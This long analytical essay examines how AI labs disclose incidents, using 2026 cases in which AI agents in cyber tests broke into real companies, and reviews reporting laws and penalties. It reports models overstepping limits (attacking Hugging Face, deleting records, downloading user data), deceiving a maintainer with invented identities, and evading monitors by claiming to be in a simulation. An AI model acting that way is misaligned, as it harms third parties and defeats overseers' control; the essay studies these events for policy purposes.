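OpenAI's posts lend this view some support. In its first account, OpenAI called the attack unprecedented, described the models' abilities as state of the art, and invited security teams to apply for access to such models. In the August post, it called the incident a "warning shot" and mentioned the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model alongside its new safeguards. OpenAI had serious reasons to write all of this, since defenders needed to know what the models could do, but it could also benefit commercially.

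The other disclosures fit the advertising explanation much less well. Anthropic stressed that Claude had used basic techniques and gone through an open connection. Irregular played down Meta's incident in the same way, and Google described a model that thought it was still inside its test. A company trying to advertise its model's power would have emphasised how difficult the break-in was. Ortutay also notes that critics of the industry blame many of these events on the companies' poor security, which reflects badly on them.

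The timing of the disclosures is stronger evidence than their tone of whether the labs welcomed the publicity. A lab that gains from publicity has a negative disclosure cost, in the terms of *Random Disclosure Costs*, so it should disclose without being asked. Meta confirmed its incident only after a news report. Google had seven weeks to publicize that Gemini could break into three companies, and chose not to. OpenAI published within two days of its alert, but Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI would probably have had to publish whether or not it welcomed the publicity.

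## Incidents not looked for and reports that leave things out

The earliest break-ins that Anthropic reported in July dated from April. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added one from January, which the company had missed when it searched its records in July. The public learned of it at least 221 days after it happened, a much longer delay than in Google's case, though Anthropic had known about it for less than six weeks.

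A lab may fail to report an incident fully because it never looked for it, looked but missed it, or found it and told only part of what it knew. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened. A heavier penalty for hiding incidents does nothing about the ones a lab hasn't found, and may give it a reason not to look for them.

### Reasons not to look

Anthropic admitted in August that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those in contractors' systems. Before July, it had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The limited monitoring was probably an oversight, but a lab can also prefer not to know about incidents, and a duty to disclose them can strengthen that preference.

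The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite described the problem in 1985 for sellers who can test their own products. In an invented example of how it could apply to a lab, there is a 34% chance that the lab's records contain an incident. Searching them costs 0.5, fixing the fault behind an incident is worth 3 to the lab, and reporting the incident costs it 4. A lab that is free to keep quiet expects to gain 0.34 × 3 − 0.5, or 0.52, by searching, so it searches, fixes any fault and tells nobody. A lab that must report whatever it finds expects 0.34 × (3 − 4) − 0.5, a loss of 0.84, so it doesn't search, and any fault stays unfixed and unreported. It would search again if reporting cost it less than about 1.5, or if it expected to lose more than 0.84 for failing to search.

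A duty to disclose also changes how the audience interprets silence. Suppose, as before, that labs without an incident are worth 1 and labs with one are worth 0.5 on average, so that the average lab is worth 0.83. If every lab obeys the duty, a silent lab hasn't searched, and the audience values it at 0.83. A lab that searches and publishes the result can also expect to be worth 0.83 on average, so if searching takes even a little effort, the lab has a reason not to search. Without the duty, the audience can't distinguish a lab that hasn't searched from one that is hiding a bad result. If searching takes little effort and labs can prove a clean result, they have a reason to search and publish to avoid that suspicion.

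Less searching isn't always a loss, because people who are free to hide bad results may search more than is worthwhile for society, as Steven Shavell pointed out in 1994. Excess searching matters most when the information only helps a seller get a better price. But information about a break-in can help other labs fix the same weakness, so society loses more when nobody looks for it.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have avoided looking for incidents, since it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts after finding the January incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin only once a company knows of an incident, and that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. A smaller lab might not learn of an incident simply because it can't afford to search for one.

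### Searches that miss

For its July search, Anthropic selected about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. There were too many to read by hand and the company wanted to publish quickly, so it used AI agents to search them. It overlooked another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering records for METR, and the January incident was among them.

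The wider search began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed those transcripts. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others that were at least as severe.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but not very demanding check. A scan that caught only 80% of incidents would still catch all four about 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to spot. The result doesn't show how many milder incidents the scan found.

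An AI reviewer can also read the right transcript and misjudge it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. The monitors would have caught the other three main incidents but missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this.

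Outside investigators had similar trouble investigating the Hugging Face attack. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to help review 1.2 million stored entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts. The agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

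Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a lab missed something or withheld it. According to The Next Web, researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites that the company had not disclosed. OpenAI may have known about them, or its review may not have reached them.

### Why a count needs more than the number of incidents

Suppose two labs have each had ten incidents. One reviews all its test runs and reports ten, while the other reviews a tenth of its runs and reports one. An audience that looks only at the totals will prefer the lab that searched less. A lab therefore has more reason to search thoroughly if everyone also publishes how many runs they reviewed.

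The number of runs is most informative when it includes only runs that could have gone wrong in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a figure for Mythos 5 alone, 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If those 43 runs are among the 122, only one of the other 79 went wrong. The separate figure makes Anthropic look worse, but it is much more useful to anyone deciding how far to trust the model.

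Anthropic's July figures, six runs out of 141,006, come to about one in 23,500. This doesn't mean Claude behaved thousands of times better in those tests than in the institute's, because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic's total covered runs in which Claude might have had it. To compare the two rates, a reader would need to know how many of Anthropic's runs had a live connection.

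The January incident also shows why a lab should explain how it chose the runs. The July total was accurate but did not include the incident.

A lab that reviews only a sample of its runs can miss incidents, and the smaller the sample, the more likely it is to miss them. Suppose a lab reviews a random fifth of its runs and finds nothing. If one run had an incident, the lab had an 80% chance of missing it. If five runs did, it still had a 33% chance of missing them all. If the lab instead finds two incidents, a reasonable estimate for all its runs is ten. But that estimate would be much too high if the lab had deliberately reviewed its riskiest runs.

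None of this shows how often AI systems cause incidents across the industry. *Deviant Machines* cautions that the public record includes only disclosed incidents, so labs that search for and publish more of them account for more of the record.

### Whether the first report is more slanted

A lab can get its numbers right and still give a slanted account of why an incident happened or how serious it was. Aghamolla, Guttman and Petrov (2021) found in *Sequential Reporting Bias* that the first of two firms to report distorts its report more than it would if both reported at once.

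In their model, two managers each have imperfect information about their own firm's value, and the two firms' values are correlated. Both must publish a report. A manager can exaggerate, but doing so harms her, and each further bit of exaggeration harms her more than the last. Investors set both share prices after seeing both reports. They know how much managers exaggerate on average and subtract it, but they can't work out exactly what each manager knew, because they don't know exactly how much exaggerating harms each one.

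The first manager's average exaggeration is

b = L / (cD)

where L is the weight that investors give the first report after adjusting it for bias, c reflects how costly distortion is, and D is how strongly the report responds to the manager's own information. Only L depends on whether the second manager reports at the same time or later.

A second manager who has read the first firm's report relies on it when writing her own and puts less weight on what she alone knows. Investors therefore learn less from her report and rely more on the first one. Exaggerating then raises the first firm's share price more, so its manager exaggerates more.

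Suppose the two firms' values are almost perfectly correlated, investors start with 1 unit of information, and the first report adds another. If the managers report together, the second report might add 0.5, which makes L equal to 1/(1 + 1 + 0.5), or 0.40. If the second manager reads the first report before writing hers, the second report might add only 0.31. L is then 0.43, and the first manager exaggerates about 8% more. Her exaggeration increases in this way whenever the values are correlated, but the increase can be very small if the correlation is weaker.

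The result doesn't mean that the first firm exaggerates more than the second. The second firm may also exaggerate more than it would under simultaneous reporting, or less. Aghamolla and colleagues find that it exaggerates more if investors can infer its manager's information precisely enough from the report.

AI labs differ from the two firms in the model. Both firms have to report, and the first knows that the second will follow, whereas OpenAI could not have known in July that Anthropic would find incidents of its own. Distorting the facts of a break-in is also risky when the victim has its own records, as Hugging Face did. In the formula, doubling c halves the exaggeration. But a victim's records can't settle why a model acted as it did, so a lab has more freedom to explain the model's behaviour favourably.

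One part of the mechanism does seem to carry over, in that later reports borrow from earlier ones. Among the labs whose incidents happened in Irregular's tests, Anthropic reported first and blamed a misconfiguration. Meta gave the same explanation within a week. Readers might have taken this as independent confirmation that the models were not much at fault, though Meta's account may have added very little. Anthropic's explanation later turned out to be too favourable, which fits the model's prediction. However, one case can't test that prediction, and Anthropic gives haste as the reason.

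### Anthropic's revised account

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the misconfiguration and said that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape or pursued aims of its own (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). It also admitted that Mythos 5 had gone to "extensive lengths" that would probably have made a human participant realize this was no longer just a test. An attentive reader therefore already had some reason to doubt Anthropic's more favorable explanation.

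Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in September. It said it should not have relied on what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It found that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

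The description of the harm also became less reassuring. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had found no evidence of lasting harm or of theft or exposure of sensitive information. In September, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 had downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Both statements could be true if the data was not sensitive and the affected company could restore the records, but readers of the July article had little reason to expect the deletions.

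Others may act on an early account before the lab corrects it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in writing the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from this explanation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled it better.

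Anthropic was probably right to publish the facts in July, though it could have done so without explaining what the model believed. Waiting for the full analysis would have delayed publication by about six weeks, while other labs might still have been running tests on machines with the same fault.

### Looking milder than the first lab

A lab that reports second can compare itself with the first, as Anthropic did with OpenAI in July. Anthropic's later findings weakened each contrast it had drawn.

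Anthropic had stressed that it found its incidents itself, but staff came across the January one only because they were preparing records for an outside reviewer. It had also stressed that its models went through an open connection, and it repeated in August that they had no need to "hack out" of anything. That is true, but it doesn't show that the models would have stopped at a closed connection. Of the models Anthropic tested in later simulations, Mythos 5 was the most willing to leave its test environment or act against outsiders. In one simulation, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved in such ways about 30% of the time.

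Anthropic's newest model had stopped its attack, but that may have been luck. When researchers re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

To its credit, Anthropic published all of this evidence itself. In September it also offered new contrasts to support its assessment of how severe the incidents were. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude working alone, and Claude had kept to its assigned exercise and never tried to conceal what it had done. Anthropic added that the safeguards on its released models would have provided further protection. The number of agents is an important difference, because about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a group that coordinates is probably harder to stop.

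Anthropic's September assessment expressly left out the AI Security Institute's tests, in which an agent had invented several identities to deceive a software maintainer. The company said it would assess those tests separately, and did so in October. Someone who read only the September assessment could easily have formed too favourable a view of how Claude behaves.

Anthropic could draw these comparisons partly because OpenAI had described its own incident in detail, and Anthropic thanked it for doing so. A lab that publishes a thorough account gives its rivals a chance to compare themselves favorably with it, so a lab that expects this has a reason to be vague even if it has decided to disclose.

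Labs can also disclose a fact where few people will notice it. On 14 August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, and most coverage focused on its decision to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the fourth section contained a more serious disclosure. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with contractors.

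### What outside reviewers add

METR also read the August risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal copy, which included examples left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

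The reviewers still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but had less confidence in its safeguards, and their main reason for reassurance will not last as models improve.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions in response to its comments. Even an unused veto is a problem, because when no review appears, readers can't tell whether the company blocked one or nobody carried one out. Investors in Dye's model similarly can't tell whether a silent manager has any news.

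METR obtained better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could say whether anything had been removed and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR also received extensive internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

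METR (2026), an outside reviewer, disagreed with Anthropic more sharply over the equivalent section of the company's February report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

METR's investigation of the four break-ins is a separate project. Under the agreement that Anthropic announced in September, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These transcripts should help METR check whether the company searched the right runs, which it failed to do in July. Interviews could help establish when staff first noticed that something was wrong.

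The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, though the two sides can extend it. To read all 481 million transcripts in that time, METR would have to read more than eight million a day, so it will have to choose a sample or rely on AI to do much of the reading. Its reviewers already know from the Hugging Face investigation that AI readers can leave out a lot.

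## What the law requires labs to report

METR can read Anthropic's transcripts only because Anthropic agreed. A reporting law doesn't depend on a lab's agreement, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed one. But California's was the only state law in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

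### Three state laws and a European one

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short, since it only has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved internal use of the model.

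New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws define a critical safety incident as California does, but they give labs 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, as Digital Policy Alert records, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

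The reporting deadlines also start at different points. California counts from the day a lab discovers a critical safety incident, and a lab might argue that it had discovered nothing until its lawyers decided that the event was one. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can start as soon as the lab learns enough to support a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same test. In New York and Illinois, a lab that has the facts therefore can't gain time by delaying its decision about whether the event qualifies, though it still has nothing to report if it has never searched its records.

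The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents promptly to the European AI Office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses such a risk. A voluntary code of practice specifies the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the code must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days after that.

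European reports must also cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm and the root cause, most of which an American lab can leave out of its short description. Signatories have to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, and give outsiders a way to report them. It would therefore be harder for a signatory to claim that it had never heard of an incident.

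| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force, but the code is voluntary |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
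| What they must report | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophes, and some deception of the developer by its model | Same as California | Same as California | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days under the code |
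| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | No general duty to publish reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

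The state penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) sets out New York's penalties. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these laws set no fine for ignoring it. For a larger developer, a first fine of $1 million would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European maximum, as the Act set it in 2024, is far higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million.

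### Whether labs had to report the Hugging Face break-in

In July, before the state's answer was known, Arnold and Llerena analyzed this question and found it unclear. Their analysis applies to all three state laws because the definitions are identical, although two were not yet in force.

The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. Losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and the same is true of tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt, so the incident wouldn't count as loss of control under these laws.

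The remaining kind of incident that requires harm occurs when a "catastrophic risk" materializes. This is a risk that a model will contribute, in one of three ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Two of those ways fit the break-in quite well, since the models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far below the required amount, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards it.

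The last kind of reportable incident, deception, is the only one that requires no injury or damage. A lab must report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the lab's controls or monitoring, but only if the model does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena could not tell from the public accounts whether OpenAI's models had tried to hide what they were doing. The models bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like deception, but they may only have been using every available means to finish the task. OpenAI's fuller report in August added that its agents had left messages for one another. That doesn't establish deception either, because agents can exchange messages without meaning to deceive anyone.

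The break-in probably meets the condition about tests. Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company when it designed the test.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and this attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries. A state lawyer could reply that the models had just done two of the three things the law lists as routes to catastrophe. That is a fair point about the type of conduct, but it doesn't show that mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage had become materially more likely.

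The duty to report is narrower than it looks because it applies only when all the conditions are met. Suppose a lab's lawyer estimates a 60% chance that an incident meets the condition for deception, 80% for the test and 30% for catastrophic risk, and treats the three as independent. The chance that it meets all three is about 14%, so the lawyer could honestly advise the lab that it need not report.

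Arnold and Llerena mainly object that officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer until they have the details a report is supposed to provide. The lab therefore makes the first judgement, much as a listed company decides whether a cyber attack is material. Such judgements can change. Anthropic changed its account of what Claude had believed in September, a month after a 15-day deadline would have passed.

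### What California and OpenAI did next

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have passed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Pho reports that Wiener called SB 53's narrower approach a mistake after it failed to cover the Hugging Face attack.

In August, OpenAI also called for a stronger law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). It had opposed the law before the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have sincerely changed its mind, but a broader reporting duty could have put more pressure on its rivals than on OpenAI, which had already made its own disclosure while Google was still keeping quiet.

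SB 53 can also make a lab's own promises binding. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it, or face a fine. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI may have broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This duty makes public commitments more credible, but it also gives a cautious lab a reason to promise less.

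Falling below the reporting threshold did not protect OpenAI from legal action by California. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company, as reported in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026), and sued it in November. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lab therefore can't assume that it is safe to disclose an incident just because the law doesn't require a report.

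### How a duty to report changes the meaning of silence

In Dye's model, a manager can hide bad news because investors don't know whether the manager has any. A dated report removes that doubt for the officials who receive it. If a journalist later exposes the incident, investigators can check when the lab knew. If they find no report, the lab has to explain whether it missed the incident or concealed it.

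If break-ins like the summer's had been reportable, OpenAI would have met even New York's 72-hour deadline, because it went public two days after its security alert. Anthropic took six days, so it would have met California's deadline but missed New York's unless it told officials before the public. California's rule would have required Google to tell officials by about mid-August, five weeks before the public heard.

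Customers would still have heard nothing, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials can pass a report to other parts of government, which makes a leak or an investigation more likely. A lab that expects either may decide to publish first. But a report that stays confidential doesn't change what customers can infer. In the earlier example, where about a third of labs had had an incident, customers would still value a silent lab at 0.82 if some silent labs had reported privately, because they couldn't tell which ones.

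Confidentiality therefore also prevents the crowding out that Franke and Simons describe, in which investors think better of silent companies because the worst ones have disclosed. Crowding out could still happen if customers wrongly believed that the law makes every lab disclose its serious incidents publicly. They would then value a silent lab at 0.95, as in the earlier example of a law that does require this, even though just as many labs would be hiding serious incidents as before.

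A lab could encourage this mistake without lying by announcing that it had reported everything the law required. Under California's reading of SB 53, a lab with several undisclosed break-ins could probably have said this in August 2026. A developer whose models were trained with just under 10²⁶ operations could say it after any incident. A testing contractor that trains no large models could too, even if its own error had contributed to the incidents, as Irregular's did.

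The yearly summaries could correct some of this, depending on what they count. If the reporting duty stays this narrow, a summary could show no incidents for a year with many break-ins, and readers might take that as good news. With a broader duty, a summary might reveal that three out of five labs had an incident, without naming them. If readers then put the chance that any given lab had an incident at 0.6, the earlier formula lowers the disclosure threshold from 0.82 to 0.67, so labs would voluntarily publish the mildest third of incidents instead of the mildest 18%. The suspicion would also hurt labs with nothing to report.

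### How broad the duty should be

Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law covers only mass harm, officials will learn little from the reports that they wouldn't learn from the news. They would base the duty to report on how much an incident adds to people's understanding of the risks. A lab might have to report anything unexpected, anything that reveals advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or any failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but not necessary. They think labs could reasonably file more of the state reports because these are so short, and lawmakers could keep the narrow definitions for more demanding reports.

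The Hugging Face attack and the break-ins at Anthropic's and Google's test targets would clearly qualify under this approach. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police is a less clear case, because it was unexpected but ended up in a spam folder.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, worries that a sweeping duty would burden companies and collect information nobody needs. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he says that such mandates are well meant but "sometimes they can backfire", and he prefers to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Test results from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs, give his objection some support. At that rate, a lab with 10,000 similar runs a year would have to file about 800 reports if each run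 counted separately.

Much of that burden comes from reporting each incident separately. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports for less urgent incidents, and a brief notice followed by a fuller account for serious ones. The lab with 800 incidents might then file four reports a year. A few reports with useful totals would probably help officials more than hundreds of nearly identical forms. Arnold and Llerena would also let regulators change the list of reportable incidents over time, so that labs could stop reporting a kind of failure once everyone understood it.

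Thierer also warns that reporting could lead to lawsuits, which would give labs a reason to write as little as possible. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, replies that taking part in one would help a company show in court that it had acted reasonably. A record of reporting and fixing faults would help a careful lab, but a lab that reported the same fault twice would give the plaintiff evidence that it knew about the fault.

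A badly designed reporting duty could also lead to less testing. Arnold and Llerena note that a company benefits from assessing less if it has to report only what its risk assessments find and no rule sets a minimum standard for those assessments. SB 53 comes close to this. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but the law does not specify what the summary must include, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* observes. Each developer's own framework must describe how the developer assesses these risks, which limits the problem, but the developer still sets much of the standard.

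The Future Society proposes requiring companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, while letting them choose whether to report near misses and operational failures. This would keep the number of compulsory reports low, but companies would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face attack. If so, the requirement would probably have missed the summer's other incidents too, since that attack was the most serious.

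Careful labs may have a commercial reason to accept a broader reporting duty. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. Something similar happened to the toy makers that lost sales in 2007 despite recalling nothing. McGregor compares AI with aviation, where passengers can know how safe flying is per mile because the government collects accident data.

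New York might be able to broaden its rules without a new law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows the state's AI office to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, including requirements to report what happens after a critical safety incident. It is unclear whether this power extends to incidents below the current threshold.

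The office will also need staff to read the reports. It announced its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, New York's attorney general created a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Arnold and Llerena worry that reports will sit unused in state agencies with limited authority, particularly when they concern national security. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

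### Audits and federal standards

An audit could help with incidents that a lab fails to report or never looks for. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. The lab must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Readers had no such assurance with METR's first review of Anthropic's August risk report, which Anthropic had the right to veto.

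The Illinois audit, however, covers only the law's section on safety frameworks, not the separate section that requires labs to report incidents. An auditor would check whether a lab had followed its own procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, which might expose an unreported one. But the law doesn't directly require the auditor to search for incidents or confirm that the lab has reported them all. Passing the audit would therefore be weaker evidence that a lab has no unreported incidents than many customers might suppose.

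Federal rules could eventually replace the state reports. All three states can let a lab comply by meeting a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. That standard can be a guidance document, so Congress might not have to pass a law. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it included independent audits of incident reporting, which the state's own law does not clearly require.

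## Penalties, leniency and confidential channels

Under the three state laws, a large AI lab that fails to report an incident faces a first fine of at most $1 million. If the lab expects a report to bring expensive lawsuits, it may prefer to risk the fine, especially when nobody is likely to find out.

### When it pays to report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when people who have caused harm should turn themselves in. Someone who reports the harm pays a reduced penalty, r, for certain. Someone who keeps quiet pays the full penalty, s, only if the authorities find out, which happens with probability p. Reporting is the better choice if r is no more than p × s. With a full penalty of $100 million and a one in five chance of getting caught, reporting is worthwhile if the reduced penalty is no more than $20 million.

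A lab that reports an incident to a regulator also has a disclosure cost, c, such as legal fees. It therefore reports if

r + c < p × s

Suppose reporting an incident costs a lab $5 million (c) and an unreported incident has a 20% chance of being discovered (p = 0.2). Even if the regulator charges nothing for a reported incident, the lab reports only if the full penalty is above $25 million. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000, so the lab stays silent. It would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught, because $1 million is less than $5 million.

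Reputation can have a much larger effect than the fine. Suppose exposure would also lose the lab $50 million in business, which a confidential report would avoid. Staying silent would then cost an expected 0.2 × $51 million, or $10.2 million, so the lab reports. But it would report even without the $1 million fine, because the lost business accounts for $10 million of the expected cost. The maximum European fine is large enough to matter by itself. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the expected fine is €60 million at the same 20% chance of getting caught.

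All of these figures depend on the chance of detection. If that chance were 2%, as it might be for an internal test with no outside victim, a fine would have to exceed $250 million to get the lab to report.

Reduced penalties for people who report themselves don't have to make anyone careless. If the reduced penalty equals the full penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, an offender expects to pay the same amount whether or not they report, so causing the harm is no more attractive than before. The authorities save the work of investigating people who come forward, and they may learn of the harm early enough to limit the damage, as with a toxic spill.

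The reduction has to be large when detection is unlikely. With a full penalty of $100 million, a lab that got half off for reporting would lose $55 million including its legal fees, against an expected $20 million if it kept quiet. It would need a discount of more than 85% to save money by reporting. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small. They suggested that some people stay silent because they underestimate the penalty or don't realise what they have done, and that others correctly judge that nobody will find out.

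### Punishment and detection

In Darden's article on the Hugging Face attack, Laseter says the worst case is that companies hide vulnerabilities because reporting one automatically brings punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. The reporting rule supports his concern: if a lab faces the full penalty whether it reports or gets caught (r equals s), it won't report as long as it sees any chance of escaping detection.

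But by the same rule, leniency isn't enough when p is close to zero. A lab then does better by staying silent even if r is zero, because disclosing would still mean paying lawyers. Laseter's argument is about r, and it only matters for labs that think they might be caught.

The best evidence on leniency comes from cartels, groups of competitors that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. Many competition authorities waive the fine for the first member to confess. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* reports that one company avoided a fine of about $1.13 billion by confessing to a car battery cartel.

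*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined 20 years of American cases and found a pattern consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. The authorities discovered more cartels immediately after a leniency programme began, and fewer later. The later fall could mean that fewer companies were forming cartels, but it is hard to be sure because researchers can count only discovered cartels.

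Leniency can also become less effective if authorities rely on it too much. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023) reports that applications in countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. One possible reason is that authorities came to rely on confessions and investigated less themselves. In the European Union, all but two of the cartel investigations that led to decisions between 2006 and 2017 began with a company seeking immunity. Cartel members have less reason to confess when they notice that authorities aren't looking for them.

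Leniency applications have since recovered somewhat. The OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016. In a later OECD comparison, which leaves out the United States, both applications and surprise inspections were lower in 2022–2024 than in 2015–2017. That fits the idea that confessions depend on inspections, though both would also fall if there were fewer cartels.

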